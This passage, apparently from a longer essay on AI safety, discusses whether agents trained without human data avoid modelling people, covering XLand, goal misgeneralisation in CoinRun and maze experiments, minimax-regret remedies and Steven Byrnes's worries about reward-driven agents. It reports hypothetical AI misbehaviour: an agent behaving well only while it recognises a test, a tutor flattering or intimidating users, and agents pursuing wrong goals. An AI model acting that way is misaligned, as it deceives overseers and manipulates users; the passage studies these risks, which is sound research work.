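An AlphaZero network trained on chess does not model people, but chess alone was never likely to produce general AI. The worlds that researchers hoped would produce it usually contained other players. Stooke and colleagues list "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and want, among the skills that players need in XLand. Players see only their own goals, so they must infer a rival's goal from its behaviour.

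One group of XLand games works like rock-paper-scissors. A player earns reward for holding a yellow sphere unless the opponent is holding a yellow or purple one. In the same way, a black sphere beats a purple one and a yellow sphere beats a black one. The best choice depends on what the opponent is about to pick up, so an agent earns more reward if it can anticipate the opponent's choice.

There is little sign that the agents became good at modelling other players. They approached another player to find out what it was doing, and removed a player that was holding an object relevant to their own goal, whatever that player intended. A simple habit could explain both behaviours. The agents also couldn't lead a follower to a particular floor without extra training. The other players were programs, so even a good model of them would not have been a model of humans in the usual sense.

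This is somewhat reassuring about the agents DeepMind built, but less so about the more general agents it hoped would follow. Better XLand agents would have needed to predict other players better, and an agent can use the same skill to mislead them. Garrabrant told Shah that an AI thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than one thinking about humans. Shah agreed that anyone trying to exclude the reasoning needed for a betrayal should probably exclude thinking about agents as well.

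A general AI would also have to deal with people eventually. In *Reward is enough*, the imagined pebble collector persuades people to help it, and the health assistant that Silver and Sutton propose learns how its user responds to advice. Learning from scratch would therefore have delayed human models more than avoided them. The delay could still be useful, because developers could study an agent's goals before it knew enough about people to hide them, but only if their tests could reveal those goals.

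### A coin at the end of the level

Companies such as Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to train agents in simulation, can watch how an agent behaves there before using it elsewhere. But an experiment on Procgen games shows that an agent can do well throughout training and still have learned the wrong goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. After 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent was good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored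 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. The 100,000 training levels were varied enough to teach the agent to jump and dodge almost anywhere, but every level had the coin at the end, so "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place.

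The team also investigated what the agent was pursuing instead. PPO, the training method, trains both a policy and a value network. On 950 images from the game, the value network gave much higher estimates near the end of a level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. If the policy had been seeking the places the value network rated highest, the agent should have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through all 114 times it got there. Apparently the value network had learned to favour the wall while the policy had learned to move right.

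Other games produced different errors:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

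In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues, who replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for their agent to cope with coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in the maze, where the agent continued to rely on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

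These remedies are easy to apply once someone knows which two things the agent has confused. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and reaching it is worth 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, so ordinary training may not correct it. The same agent may score nothing if the cheese is always elsewhere after training.

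Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method uses an adversary that chooses the mazes with the highest regret, which the Adaptive Agent's curriculum also estimated, to speed up learning. An agent that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it isn't, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to follow it. They proved that if training comes within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent is also within ε of the best possible average score on any selection of levels the adversary could have chosen. Ordinary training has no such guarantee if the revealing levels make up a share of ε or less.

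In the experiments, existing methods based on regret resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training but didn't always prevent it. The proof also assumes that the simulator can produce the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions are reasonable for mazes, but an agent trained in a simulation and then released into the real world will meet situations that the simulator couldn't produce.

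These were small networks playing simple games, so the results don't show how often a general agent would learn the wrong goal. A language model trained by RL could also learn the wrong goal if two goals always earned reward together, so the problem isn't confined to learning from scratch. But the results undermine the assumption that an agent is safe because it doesn't model humans. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument gives a reason to think such an agent would be worse at manipulation, but little reason to think it would pursue the right goal.

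### Is a learner driven by reward harder to align?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might work like the brain, thinks learners driven mainly by reward would be more dangerous than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI", a different kind of AI from today's language models. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, the AI he expects would pursue its goals ruthlessly, with no concern for whether people live or die.

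A language model first learns to imitate people, so it begins with many human habits, including some decent ones. An agent trained only by reward keeps whatever behaviour earned the most reward, which programmers have to define in code. Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will have more in common with MuZero than with language models. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that no one knows how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people.

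Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting rewards according to the user's satisfaction, but an AI Spanish tutor could satisfy its user by teaching well, by flattering them, or by making them afraid to complain. Developers could look for bad behaviour, change the reward and train the agent again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and expects it to fail catastrophically in the end. For example, an agent clever enough to recognise a test might behave well only until the test is over, so watching it in simulation would give false reassurance.

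Some readers were more hopeful. One tentatively suggested that companies may have to stop agents from exploiting faulty rewards before the agents can become extremely capable, and that this work would produce useful safety tools. It would not solve the CoinRun problem, where the reward was correct. Another reader hoped that agents that keep learning would learn badly at first, so that people would see the danger before it became serious. Byrnes points out that the relevant parts of the brain's reward system don't seem very complicated, yet people have good values at least sometimes. A suitable reward function may therefore exist, but nobody knows how to write it.

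Byrnes and the 2019 proposal emphasise different effects of human data. Such data gives an AI the knowledge it needs to manipulate people, but it may also give the AI habits that make it less inclined to do so. Both effects could occur in the same AI. No experiment has compared a general agent trained on human data with one trained from scratch, because nobody has built the second kind.

The contrast has also become less sharp as language models have received more RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was a program, much like the rewards that worry Byrnes, and its network had already been trained on a large part of the web. Such a model combines extensive knowledge of people with training that rewards results. It can understand a request in ordinary English, which no XLand agent could, so it at least avoids part of the task-specification difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant conceded.

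### Narrow systems and filtered text

Building AI that does not model humans still makes sense for specialised systems. In the 2021 conversation, Shah cited AlphaFold as evidence that an AI can do excellent science without modelling people, though he would have bet against building a general scientific reasoner this way. AlphaFold's predictions are also easy to audit in the way Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. A biologist can check a predicted protein structure against a laboratory measurement, which doesn't depend on how convincing the prediction looks. The check is less independent when a language model chooses the protein and interprets the result.

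Among the powerful mathematical systems, AlphaProof came fairly close to STEM AI, because it trained on code and mathematics and Lean checked its proofs. But it still needed Gemini to translate problems written by people into Lean, and a year later DeepMind used a version of Gemini at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even in pure mathematics, developers found it convenient to use a system that modeled humans. This was the competitive disadvantage Kumar and Garrabrant had feared for AI that did not.

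Developers who need text could instead try to remove the parts about people. A filter might look for psychology, advice on persuasion, and descriptions of how laboratories test their models. Removing everything that reveals how people think would be far harder than removing a single subject, because people wrote all of the text for other people to read. For example, a physics textbook may warn that students often forget a minus sign, and a code comment may explain that users kept pressing the wrong button. A very strict filter would also remove much of what lets a language model understand requests, and that ability was one of the main advantages language models had over agents trained from scratch.

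A partial filter could still help, because the audit argument is a matter of degree. In the transit example, reviewers approved 60% of the bad designs from a system that modeled their preferences. If filtering cut that to 30% without making the designs worse, an approved design's chance of being good would rise from 60% to 75%. Later training could undo some of this gain. If people rate the model's answers, as they did for InstructGPT, the model learns from the ratings what people approve of, even if the filter removed every document on the subject.
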